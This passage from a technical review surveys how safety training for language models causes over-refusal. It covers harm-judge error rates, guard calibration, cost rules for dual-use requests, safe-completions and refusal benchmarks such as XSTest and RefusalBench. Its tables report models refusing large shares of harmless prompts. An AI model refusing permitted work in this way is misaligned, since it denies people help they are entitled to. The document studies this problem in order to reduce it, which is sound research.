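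A further test isolates the reward's effect better. The researchers kept the human-data reward model, which favored refusing, and added the rule-based reward to it. In a smaller policy, over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points. Adding the rules to another reward model, trained on outdated safety data, cut over-refusals by 10 points and also improved safety. The method can correct for a biased reward model because it fits the weights to the total reward. If the reward model scores refusals of harmless requests too highly, fitting raises the penalty for refusing until helpful answers rank first.

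Mu and colleagues also varied the size of the grader, which is the nearest any of these studies comes to varying a judge's error rate. For each grader they measured how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one:

| Grader | Errors on requests to answer | Errors on requests to refuse outright |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 5.4% | 0.6% |
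| Large | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Over-refusals became rarer with larger graders, while safety stayed about the same. This is expected from the error rates, because the small graders made most of their mistakes on requests that deserved an answer, and even the worst of them usually ranked responses correctly when the right response was a refusal. But these rates count any flawed response that outranked the ideal one, whether it was a refusal or just badly written, so they are not false-alarm rates. The test also used a different grader each time, which changed the pattern of errors as well as their number.

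### Changing only the labels

Lyu and Rahmani's experiment with two sets of preference labels, described earlier, separates the effect of the labels from that of the rest of the training method. Judging each request only once, instead of again with every answer, reversed 65 of the 465 labels. They also compared the labels from these shared judgments with verdicts from the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B, acting directly as a judge. The two methods gave opposite labels to 93 of the 443 pairs that both could label.

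The policy was Gemma-4-12B, and each of the five paired runs used a different random seed. The table gives the effect, in percentage points with 95% intervals, of using the labels built from shared judgments instead of the alternative.

| Alternative labels | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Request judged again with each answer | −2.99 (−4.15 to −1.82) | +0.24 (−0.04 to 0.53) |
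| Direct verdicts from the judge | −5.11 (−5.53 to −4.69) | +0.24 (−0.10 to 0.59) |

Before this training, Gemma refused 45.2% of the harmless requests. Training on the labels from shared judgments lowered the rate to 40.5%, but training on the direct verdicts left it almost unchanged at 45.6%. The direct verdicts therefore failed to make the model less cautious, even though the training pairs mostly favored helpful answers over unjustified refusals.

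The narrow intervals reflect only the variation between seeds. When the researchers repeated the main comparison on the 443 pairs instead of all 465, the difference grew from 2.99 to 4.14 points, almost to the edge of the original interval. Both comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers designed the one with direct verdicts after seeing the results of the other. They also took the training pairs from those their rule-based method had selected, rather than using the direct judge to select a separate set.

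The test stopped every output at 200 tokens, or word fragments, so most answers to harmless requests were incomplete. In the main comparison, 70.1% of outputs on harmless requests and 18.2% of those on toxic requests reached the limit. Raising it to 2,048 tokens let every answer finish and changed none of the refusal counts. But the refusal detector checks only the first 400 characters for set patterns, so it would miss a refusal that came later in an answer. The experiment shows that the labels changed how often the model opened with a refusal, but it does not show whether the additional answers were any good.

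In a comparison with six human raters, the labeling model wrongly marked 43 of 182 requests as asking for step-by-step instructions and never made the opposite mistake. Under the fixed rules, that mark makes a refusal "justified" whenever the topic is sensitive, so these errors could produce false alarms. The study does not measure how many final labels they changed. The labeling model also declined to label 8 of the 200 requests in this comparison, all of them harmful requests about self-harm. A reward needs a rule for such cases, because treating a missing verdict as "harmful" would penalize the policy regardless of what it wrote.

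### Over-refusal when the reward does ask for answers

Adding a reward for harmless requests does not guarantee that over-refusal stays low. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. A tenth of the harmless requests came from a collection that resembles harmful ones. On harmful requests, the harm judge was OpenAI's Moderation API, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in several categories of harm:

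safety reward = 1 − the highest harm score of the final answer

For harmless requests, the reward was the average of a helpfulness score and a score from GPT-5-mini for not refusing. The harm judge never scored answers to these requests, so its false alarms could not directly penalize those answers.

Kim and Kumar suspected that models over-refuse because their reasoning avoids any unsafe interpretation of a request. They added a reward, capped at 0.3, for reasoning that explored harmful ideas before the model reached a safe answer. When they applied the sum of this reward and the existing one to the whole output, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to harmless requests became less helpful. The final answers had reached a high safety score early on, so the reward for harmful reasoning dominated the rest of training. Kim and Kumar fixed this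 by rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately, and named the resulting model SEAR-1.5B.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the safety of the answer only (harmful requests) | 0.892 |
| Added reasoning reward, applied to the whole output | 0.910 |
| SEAR-1.5B, with separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |
| TARS-7B, an earlier and larger safety-trained model | 0.909 |

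The first three models were trained with the same harm judge, data and reward for harmless requests, so better verdicts on harm can't explain the differences between them.

The combined score makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement concerns refusals. It is the quadratic mean of two rates, the share of attacks the model withstood (D) and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it did not refuse (C):

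score = √((D² + C²) / 2)

A model that refused every request would still score 0.707. Because D can't exceed 1, a model that scored 0.930 could have refused up to about 15% of the harmless requests, and one that scored 0.892 could have refused up to about 23%. Kim and Kumar plot the two rates separately but don't print their values. They also made each of the three models they compared by averaging the parameters of four training runs, which hides how much the results varied between runs.

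In a much larger run, over-refusal increased even though the reward penalized it. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes training a specialist safety model and then transferring its behavior to the released model, Beam. The judge labeled each response as an answer, a refusal or a "pivot", a response that steers away from the request. The reward went only to answers on harmless requests and only to refusals or pivots on harmful ones. To reduce errors, Reflection also gave the judge context, such as the earlier conversation or the original harmful request behind a disguised one. Harmful requests outnumbered harmless ones five to one.

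During reinforcement learning, the rate of correct refusals and pivots on harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to its earlier value, while the rate of answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. Transferring the behavior to the released model, Beam, then lowered the first rate by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. Beam answered 81.5% of harmless requests in the company's own conversational tests. If the changes apply one after another to that same measure, the safety model answered about 83% of harmless requests before reinforcement learning and 74% after it, so unwarranted refusals and pivots would have risen from roughly 17% to 26% before falling to 18.5% in Beam.

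Reflection saw the same rise and partial reversal across its training iterations, so the pattern was probably not an accident of one run. The five-to-one mixture may have caused it by giving the policy many more opportunities to earn a reward by refusing. Mu and colleagues' experiments support this explanation, since they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal when they varied the ratio of requests to refuse and requests to answer. False alarms by the judge could also have contributed, for example if it mislabeled good answers as pivots. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives neither the judge's error rates nor a run with a different mixture, so the cause remains unclear. Reflection's tests also use a similar judging setup, so they could repeat the training judge's mistakes without revealing them.

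An earlier comparison at Reflection suggests that over-refusal also depends on the size of the policy model. The company enlarged the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe, including the reward, the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A larger model may be better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones that look similar, so learning to refuse the harmful ones affects the harmless ones less. Whatever the reason, a refusal rate measured on a small pilot model may be a poor estimate for a large one.

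How finely a reward is graded can also affect what a model refuses. *SafeMCP* (2026) trains a safeguard that filters the tools AI agents can use. When the researchers replaced its reward with a sparser, pass-or-fail version, the score on harmless tasks dropped from 0.69 to 0.59, while the score on harmful tasks stayed low, at 0.19. *SafeMCP* attributes the drop to the lack of a useful learning signal in a two-valued reward, which can push the policy toward extreme caution. A harm judge that returns only "safe" or "harmful" gives this kind of reward unless the team combines it with a more graded signal.

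## Requests with unclear intent

Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display may be preparing for July 4th, working on a school project or building a bomb. Yuan and colleagues use this question to introduce dual-use requests. The harm judge receives the same text whoever sends it. If 1,000 people ask and 30 of them mean harm, a verdict of "harmless" is wrong about 30 senders and a verdict of "harmful" is wrong about 970. A more accurate judge could not avoid these errors, because nothing in the text separates the two groups. The correct label is the proportion of senders who mean harm, here 3%.

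Annotators can't supply that proportion directly. They might all find the question worrying and mark it harmful even though 97% of the senders are harmless, or they might split evenly because they hold different values. Whoever writes the content rules still has to decide whether the policy may answer, by weighing the harm of helping the 30 harmful senders against the harm of turning away the 970 harmless ones.

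### Weighing harm against refusal

Let p be the probability that the sender will use the answer to do harm, H the cost of that harm, and R the cost of refusing a harmless sender. Refusing is the cheaper option when

p × H > (1 − p) × R

or, rearranged, when p is above R / (R + H). In the table, R is 1 and p is 3%. The mild harm, with a cost of 4, could be a pupil getting past a school's web filter. The grave harm, with a cost of 10,000, could be someone growing a dangerous virus.

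| | Mild harm | Grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse when p is above | 20% | 0.01% |
| Expected cost of answering | 0.12 | 300 |
| Expected cost of refusing | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cheaper option | Answer | Refuse |

These values are only illustrative, and people will disagree about real ones. H should include only the harm that the answer adds, which is small if any library holds the same information. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar test in OpenAI's revised rules on illicit behavior, based on whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action".

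Flagging the virus request turns away 97 harmless people out of 100, but it follows the cost rule. If the content rules forbid such answers to everyone, the verdict is not a false alarm and the policy's refusal is not an over-refusal. Harmless people are then turned away because of a choice made by the people who wrote the rules. Flagging the question about the web filter, however, is an error. The judge may have overestimated p, for instance by putting it at 30% instead of 3%, or applied a threshold meant for graver harms. Correcting the first mistake requires better probabilities, and correcting the second requires a different threshold, but a bare "harmful" verdict doesn't reveal which mistake the judge made.

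### What calibration measures

Most guards are language models that write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and their probabilities come from the scores (logits) they give to those two words. In Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, the conversion is

P(unsafe) = e^(unsafe score) / (e^(safe score) + e^(unsafe score))

The judge's confidence is the probability of whichever verdict it gives, so with two options it is at least 50%. A judge is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, a team sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts.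 Here is an example with 1,000 verdicts:

| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 800 | 98% | 90% | 8 points | 6.4 |
| 70–90% | 120 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| 50–70% | 80 | 60% | 55% | 5 points | 0.4 |

The ECE is 8.0%. This judge is overconfident in every bin, and most of the total comes from verdicts it was nearly certain about.

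A judge can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 30% of the test requests are harmful, a judge that gives every request a 30% chance of harm has an ECE of zero but does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones. ECE is also almost uninformative about the tiny probabilities that matter for grave harms. By the rule of three, confirming that a stated probability of 0.01% is not too low would take about 30,000 requests given that probability, none of them harmful. For the gravest harms, forbidding a defined class of answers is therefore more practical than setting a threshold on a judge's probability.

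Even a perfectly calibrated guard doesn't estimate the p in the cost rule, which is the share of senders who mean harm. The guard is trained on labeled texts, so a score of 0.55 means an estimated 55% chance that the text would be labeled "unsafe". A team can use that score to apply content rules that already reflect the costs, but it can't derive the rules from the score.

### How well guards are calibrated

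Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 public datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. On a set of test requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. WildGuard was accurate but poorly calibrated on requests disguised to get around safety training, with an F1 of 92.8 and an ECE of 34.9%.

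Calibration also depended on which model had written the answers. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr, another chat model. A team that plans to use a guard's probabilities in a reward therefore has to check their calibration, as well as the guard's error rates, on its own policy's answers.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers 13 guards. One of them is the team's own LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The table gives ECE for some of the guards, with an average over seven test sets, including the two shown. XSTest mixes harmless requests with similar harmful ones, while the version of PHTest used here contains only harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill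 a mosquito.

| Guard | Average | XSTest requests | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 5.3% | 15.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 3.3% | 23.8% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 10.5% | 30.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 7.9% | 23.5% |

WildGuard, NemoGuard and Qwen3Guard are much worse calibrated on the harmless lookalikes than on average. The two Llama Guards are not, but Llama Guard 4 had a much higher log loss than WildGuard (1.69 compared with 0.48). Log loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily.

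Lek and colleagues also revealed test requests to the guards a tenth at a time. The estimated probability of harm should rise gradually as evidence accumulates, but existing guards often jumped from a low probability to near-certainty when a single phrase appeared. The phrase "credit card details" caused such a jump in a request about a fictional character, and moving the phrase elsewhere in the sentence could reverse the verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards' scores also shift when someone paraphrases an answer without changing its meaning. Training a guard to score paraphrases alike also improved its calibration.

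None of this directly measures confidence on requests whose intent is truly unclear. Lek and colleagues removed the requests that PHTest marks as controversial, and most people would easily recognize the mosquito question as harmless. *PluriHarms* comes closer, because Li and colleagues chose most of its 150 requests from the middle of the harm scale. They compared WildGuard's output with people's ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its probabilities were off by 0.364 on average, barely better than random guesses at 0.386, and its yes-or-no verdicts were worse than chance at 0.403. GPT-4.1, asked for a harm score without any examples, was off by 0.263. A harm rating is not a probability, so even a calibrated guard would not match the ratings exactly. Guards still seem to be overconfident near the boundary, but the evidence from ambiguous requests is thin and mostly concerns this one guard.

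A judge that reasons before its verdict doesn't solve the problem. According to *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 models that reason before deciding are overconfident, and they stay overconfident after standard reinforcement learning.

### Recalibrating without hiding disagreement

The simplest repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides the judge's scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. If the "unsafe" score is 4 points above the "safe" score, the probability of "unsafe" is 98%. With T at 2, it falls to 88%. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better for verdicts on answers, while contextual calibration worked better for verdicts on requests. Contextual calibration estimates a guard's built-in leaning from an input without content and corrects for it. Temperature scaling never changes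 which verdict is more likely, so it helps only if the reward uses the probability itself or a cutoff other than 50%.

The choice of T depends on the labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* how majority votes can make calibration worse. They built a small artificial dataset with two clear groups of examples and an ambiguous group, where 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another. Majority voting gives every ambiguous example the first label, so the disagreement disappears from the data. Temperature scaling on the majority labels lowered the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against the annotators' actual choices from 6.26% to 9.64%, because it made the classifier more confident about the ambiguous group.

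The same would happen to a harm judge if the team kept only the majority verdict on each borderline answer. The test would then show good calibration where calibration was worst. Tao and colleagues found that fitting T to individual annotators' labels remedies this. One label per example, drawn at random from the annotators, worked as well as the full distribution. Their tests used images and questions about whether one sentence implies another, not harm, but the argument doesn't depend on the subject.

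Old labels may need more than recalibration. For *Paved with True Intents*, annotators relabeled requests from WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train WildGuard. They kept 72.5% of the original labels, changed 15.2% from safe to harmful, and changed 12.3% from harmful to safe. The share of harmful requests rose by only 2.9 percentage points, so checking that share alone would not have revealed how many labels changed.

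### What a threshold does to the reward

A pass/fail reward discards the judge's exact probability of harm. With a cutoff at 0.5, answers with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both get a reward of 0, while an answer at 0.45 gets 1. The table shows how this affects a group of four answers to one request, using the advantage formula from the training loop. The graded reward is 1 minus the probability of harm, the form that Kim and Kumar used.

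| Probability of harm | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.95 | +1.41 |
| 0.45 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.55 | +0.16 |
| 0.55 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.05 | −1.41 |

Training suppresses the doubtful answer as strongly as the flagrant one under the pass/fail reward, but only a ninth as strongly under the graded reward. This works only if the judge's scores reflect doubt. If an overconfident judge scores the doubtful answer 0.99 instead of the 0.55 it should get, training under the graded reward again suppresses it about as strongly as the flagrant one. A refusal would also still earn close to a full point.

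A team with a trustworthy estimate of p could build the cost rule into the reward by giving a refusal 0 and an answer

(1 − p) × R − p × H

For the mild harm, an answer earns +0.75 when p is 5%, 0 when it is 20% and −1.75 when it is 55%. Training therefore favors answering when p is below 20% and refusing when it is above, more strongly the further p is from 20%. Errors in p that average out to zero also cancel in this reward, whereas with a cutoff a small error can change the reward by a full point. None of the training runs described earlier used such a reward, and it would need a much better estimate of senders' intent than guards now provide.

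The judge could also abstain when it is uncertain. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a guard that decides a case only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise refers it to a person or a stronger model. A version without the paper's full calibration training was very accurate on the cases it decided, but only because it decided the easy ones and referred most of the rest. During training, the stronger model could supply the missing verdicts. Dropping the uncertain cases would take less compute, but the policy would get no training on the requests where it most needs guidance.

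### A third label: "controversial"

Another way to handle doubt is Qwen3Guard's middle verdict, "controversial", which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which applications' rules might differ. Few such examples existed, so the Qwen team generated the labels. They split the training data in half and trained strict and lenient classifiers on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each half's classifiers then labeled the other half, and any text on which the strict and lenient ones disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore reflects disagreement between classifiers, not disagreement among people or the share of senders who mean harm.

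Strict mode counts the middle verdict as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe. The F1 scores of the 4B guard shift between the two modes much as the 8B guard's did:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat requests | 69.5 | 82.8 |
| Aegis requests | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| SafeRLHF answers | 69.8 | 64.5 |
| BeaverTails answers | 86.6 | 85.2 |
| XSTest answers | 92.7 | 92.4 |

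The model and its verdicts are the same in both columns. Loose mode scores 13 points higher than the other mode on ToxicChat, whose labels are permissive, and 14 points lower on Aegis, whose labels are strict. A version of the guard with only two labels scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis, below the better mode on each.

The choice matters much less for answers, because there is less to disagree about once the answer is visible. For requests, the Qwen team suspects that some datasets label borderline cases as safe on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others label them as unsafe so that they are blocked before the model answers.

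The guard-only training run used strict mode, so a borderline answer received a reward of 0, the same as detailed instructions for a crime, while a flat refusal received 1. If the policy answered a dual-use request with a careful general explanation and the guard labeled it controversial, training made such explanations rarer and refusals more common. This is an error only if the content rules allow the explanation. Strict mode may be right under rules as strict as those behind Aegis, but under rules like ToxicChat's, many of these labels would be false alarms.

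The hybrid reward gives −10 or less to "unsafe" answers, but the formula doesn't specify whether "unsafe" includes controversial answers. If it does, a controversial answer scores below an ordinary refusal, which scores −5. If it doesn't, the answer keeps its full helpfulness score. A team that copies the formula has to choose, and the choice will largely determine how the policy treats dual-use requests.

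Giving the middle verdict half a point would separate borderline answers from flagrant ones, but a refusal would still earn more, so the reward also has to count helpfulness. If it multiplies safety by helpfulness, a borderline answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 earns 0.45, which is more than a refusal worth 0.3 but less than one worth 0.6.

Other developers include unclear requests in training without a separate category for them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes safety training on harmless, gray-area and harmful requests, but its scoring rule has only two categories, harmless and harmful. The rule therefore has to treat each gray-area request as one or the other, and an answer earns either the full reward or none.

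### Safe-completions: judging the answer

The cost rule so far has allowed only two options, answering in full or refusing. A partial answer can be better than either. Take a request with H at 20 and R at 1, and suppose a general answer without operational detail would reduce the harm to 2 and cost a harmless sender 0.3 in lost usefulness. If 10% of senders mean harm, the expected costs are

- full answer: 0.1 × 20 = 2.0
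- refusal: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- general answer: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47

The general answer has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 1.6% and 26%. Within that range, the policy can do well without a precise estimate of p. The yes-or-no rule would switch from answering to refusing at 4.8%, so a small error in p could reverse its decision.

OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025 under the name *safe-completions*. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise and the other more like a request for help doing it. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to comply or refuse based on apparent intent, answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. GPT-5 withheld the technical details even in response to the first request,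 but it pointed to professional standards and licensed technicians and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

The model first learns from examples of direct answers, general answers within the safety limits, and refusals that offer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the multiplied reward discussed earlier, helpfulness × safety, with both scores between 0 and 1. The safety score is 0 for a clear or severe violation of the content rules, 1 for a compliant response, and in between for a minor or borderline violation. The helpfulness score counts either doing what the user asked or helping indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safer. The judge no longer has to decide what the user intends, although the rules still call for a refusal when someone openly states a wish to do harm.

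To test the method, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept everything else the same. They sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, had each model answer every prompt four times, and used a reasoning model to grade the answers. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, but those models differ in many other ways.

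| Apparent intent | Controlled pair: effect of safe-completions | GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 points safer, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful (scale 1–4) | 10 points safer, much more helpful |

Helpfulness here covers only the answers that the grader found safe. The controlled pair is the better evidence, and it supports the main claim because safety improved on exactly the requests where intent was unclear. Safety fell slightly in one category, malicious requests about illicit behavior. The researchers think the extra failures are probably less severe, because the safe-completion models' unsafe answers were generally milder.

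The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests comes partly from the scale. A flat refusal scores 1, advice about safety scores 2 and a concrete alternative scores 3, so adding alternatives to refusals raises a model's score. Yuan and colleagues also remark that their intent classifier "tends to lean conservative" and labels some requests malicious that are arguably dual-use. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving useful general answers to people whose requests were wrongly labelled malicious. If the reward had been based on intent, the same errors would have taught the model to refuse those requests.

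People who had not seen OpenAI's rules reached similar conclusions when they compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

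OpenAI still calls this approach "safe completions." Its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has a section on "Safe Completions" and another on safe completions for users under 18.

### The new error: how much detail is too much

Most of the malicious requests that Mishra and colleagues tested drew safe answers, which is a good reason to judge answers instead of requests. But a classifier that judges answers has to decide when a general explanation becomes usable help, so it can misjudge the level of detail instead of the sender's intent.

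Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, examine how models handle that boundary. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers of 20 models. The results for dual-use requests, averaged over the models, were:

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
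|---|---|---|
| General answer to the original request | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without instructions can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. A reward therefore can't count an answer as safe just because it is general. Leaving out detail may still make a given answer safer, because models may give general answers to the more dangerous requests, which would raise the unsafe rate for those answers. Changing the task worked better. Asked about the weak points of a lock, for instance, a model could explain how to choose a secure one.

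The grader was least reliable on dual-use requests. Human annotators rated the harm of answers to 120 requests on a scale from 0 to 3. The grader's scores averaged 0.08 points below theirs on both harmless and malicious requests, but 0.71 points below on dual-use ones. The true share of unsafe answers may therefore be higher than the table shows. If such a grader were used as the harm judge in training, its errors on dual-use requests would mostly be misses, which would reward the policy for giving too much detail. An overconfident guard that reacts to alarming phrases would instead produce false alarms on the same requests.

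Small changes in wording also mattered. Each dual-use request came in a set of five versions. Models answered every version safely in 53% of the sets and every version unsafely in 21%. In the remaining 25%, the answers were mixed. Part of this variation may be due to chance in the models' sampling or inconsistent grading, since each version was answered and graded separately.

The researchers then asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, often classified these requests as ones to refuse or answer only in a limited way. Other models more often classified them as needing no caution. A better judge of intent would do little to fix GPT-5.4's failures, since the model can already identify the risk. Fixing them would require a reward that reliably detects when an answer becomes too specific.

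Some classifiers that judge answers still react to the apparent intent of the request. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe request, the share of answers that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard and 21 for Llama Guard 3, but almost zero for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate instructions for judging requests and answers. Some of the change could be legitimate, because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. But if a classifier penalizes a careful answer because the request sounded suspicious, a reward based on answers will again favor refusing. Before training, a team can run the same test on its own classifier with safe partial answers that its policy wrote.

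## Measuring refusals after training

After training, a team can count wrong refusals directly by sending the policy prompts that the content rules allow and prompts that they forbid, then recording how often it refuses each kind. Public benchmarks supply ready-made prompts. The conclusions a team can draw from a benchmark depend on how its creators found the prompts and who decided which were harmless.

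### Where the prompts come from

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand, with 250 safe prompts in ten categories and 200 unsafe ones. The set is small enough for people to check every label, but a Stanford collection of results from 81 models lists it as saturated, meaning that scores no longer separate the best models. A model that refuses 10 of the 250 safe prompts has a refusal rate of 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 7%, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from a model that refuses 3%. The prompts have also been public since 2023, and developers may have trained on them or on close imitations. XSTest still works as a quick check for refusals triggered by a single word such as "kill".

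*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts that are meant to be harmless but likely to draw refusals. It also includes 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything, and a subset of about 1,000 hard prompts that were difficult even for the strongest of the 32 models tested. The set is large enough to measure refusal rates for each topic, but too large for people to realistically check every label.

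Choosing a hard subset can also concentrate labeling errors. Suppose 2% of the 80,000 prompts are actually harmful, and models refuse 90% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. If the hard subset consists of the refused prompts, it contains 1,440 harmful prompts and 3,920 harmless ones. A model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one would appear to over-refuse on 27% of the subset.

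*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 31,920 harmless prompts near the boundary of what a model should answer. The prompts were generated automatically and validated by humans. They cover seven health categories, including self-harm and medical misinformation, and vary in how ambiguous the user's intent is. Among the 30 models tested, those optimized for safety often refused up to 80% of the hard prompts, while those specialized in medicine often sacrificed safety for usefulness.

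Zhang and colleagues also found more over-refusal in large models such as GPT-5 and Llama 4 than in some smaller ones. Their health comparison mixes models from different developers, so training methods could explain the difference. But Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, found a similar increase with the training recipe held fixed. They gave models survey questions about values and measured how much more often the models refused sensitive questions than neutral ones. The gap was 9.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo 3 and 25.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. Reflection's safety model, however, over-refused less after the company enlarged it, so a team can't assume that a larger policy will over-refuse either more or less.

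### Matched prompts in biology

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, labeled prompts using official classifications of organisms and toxins. They wrote 47 matched sets of three protein-design prompts, 141 in total. Each set keeps the task the same and changes the target protein:

- The harmless version uses a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- The borderline version uses a protein from an organism that requires a level 3 laboratory or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
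- The high-risk version, which the paper calls "dual-use", uses a toxin or a protein from an organism that is on the US select agent list or requires a level 4 laboratory.

One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human growth-factor receptor in the first version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second, and a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus* in the third. The researchers checked that prompt lengths did not differ significantly between the risk levels and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. The matching isn't exact, since the prompts in this set also name different software and binding strengths. These differences are unlikely to explain large gaps across all 47 sets.

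In May 2026, 19 models answered each prompt five times. Three judge models from different companies sorted most of the answers, and none judged a model from its own company. The overall refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The five answers per prompt add less precision than they seem to. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of its 235 attempts at harmless prompts, with a published interval of 71% to 82%. If the five answers to each prompt always agreed, the sample would effectively be 47 prompts, and the interval would widen to about 63% to 86%.

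Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt. In the main test, every model received the same two-sentence system prompt, which asked for a helpful computational biology assistant. The researchers then tried four other system prompts with five models on 36 of the test prompts. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. The other three models had refused almost nothing in the main test, but their rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. A team should therefore test its policy with the system prompt it will use in deployment, and keep that prompt fixed when comparing versions of the policy.

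### Testing harmful prompts beside harmless ones

Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.4% of the harmless biology prompts. That figure is misleading on its own because the model refuses almost nothing else either. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Each was a request for a procedure to optimize some harmful property, with no defensive or medical purpose. Mistral Large 3 refused one of 75 attempts on these prompts.

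A simple score that takes both sides into account is

J = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

This is Youden's J again, applied to the trained policy instead of the harm judge. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. The table gives J twice, once with the high-risk research prompts as the harmful group and once with the control prompts.

| Model | Overall refusals | Harmless | High-risk | Control | J, high-risk | J, control |
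|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
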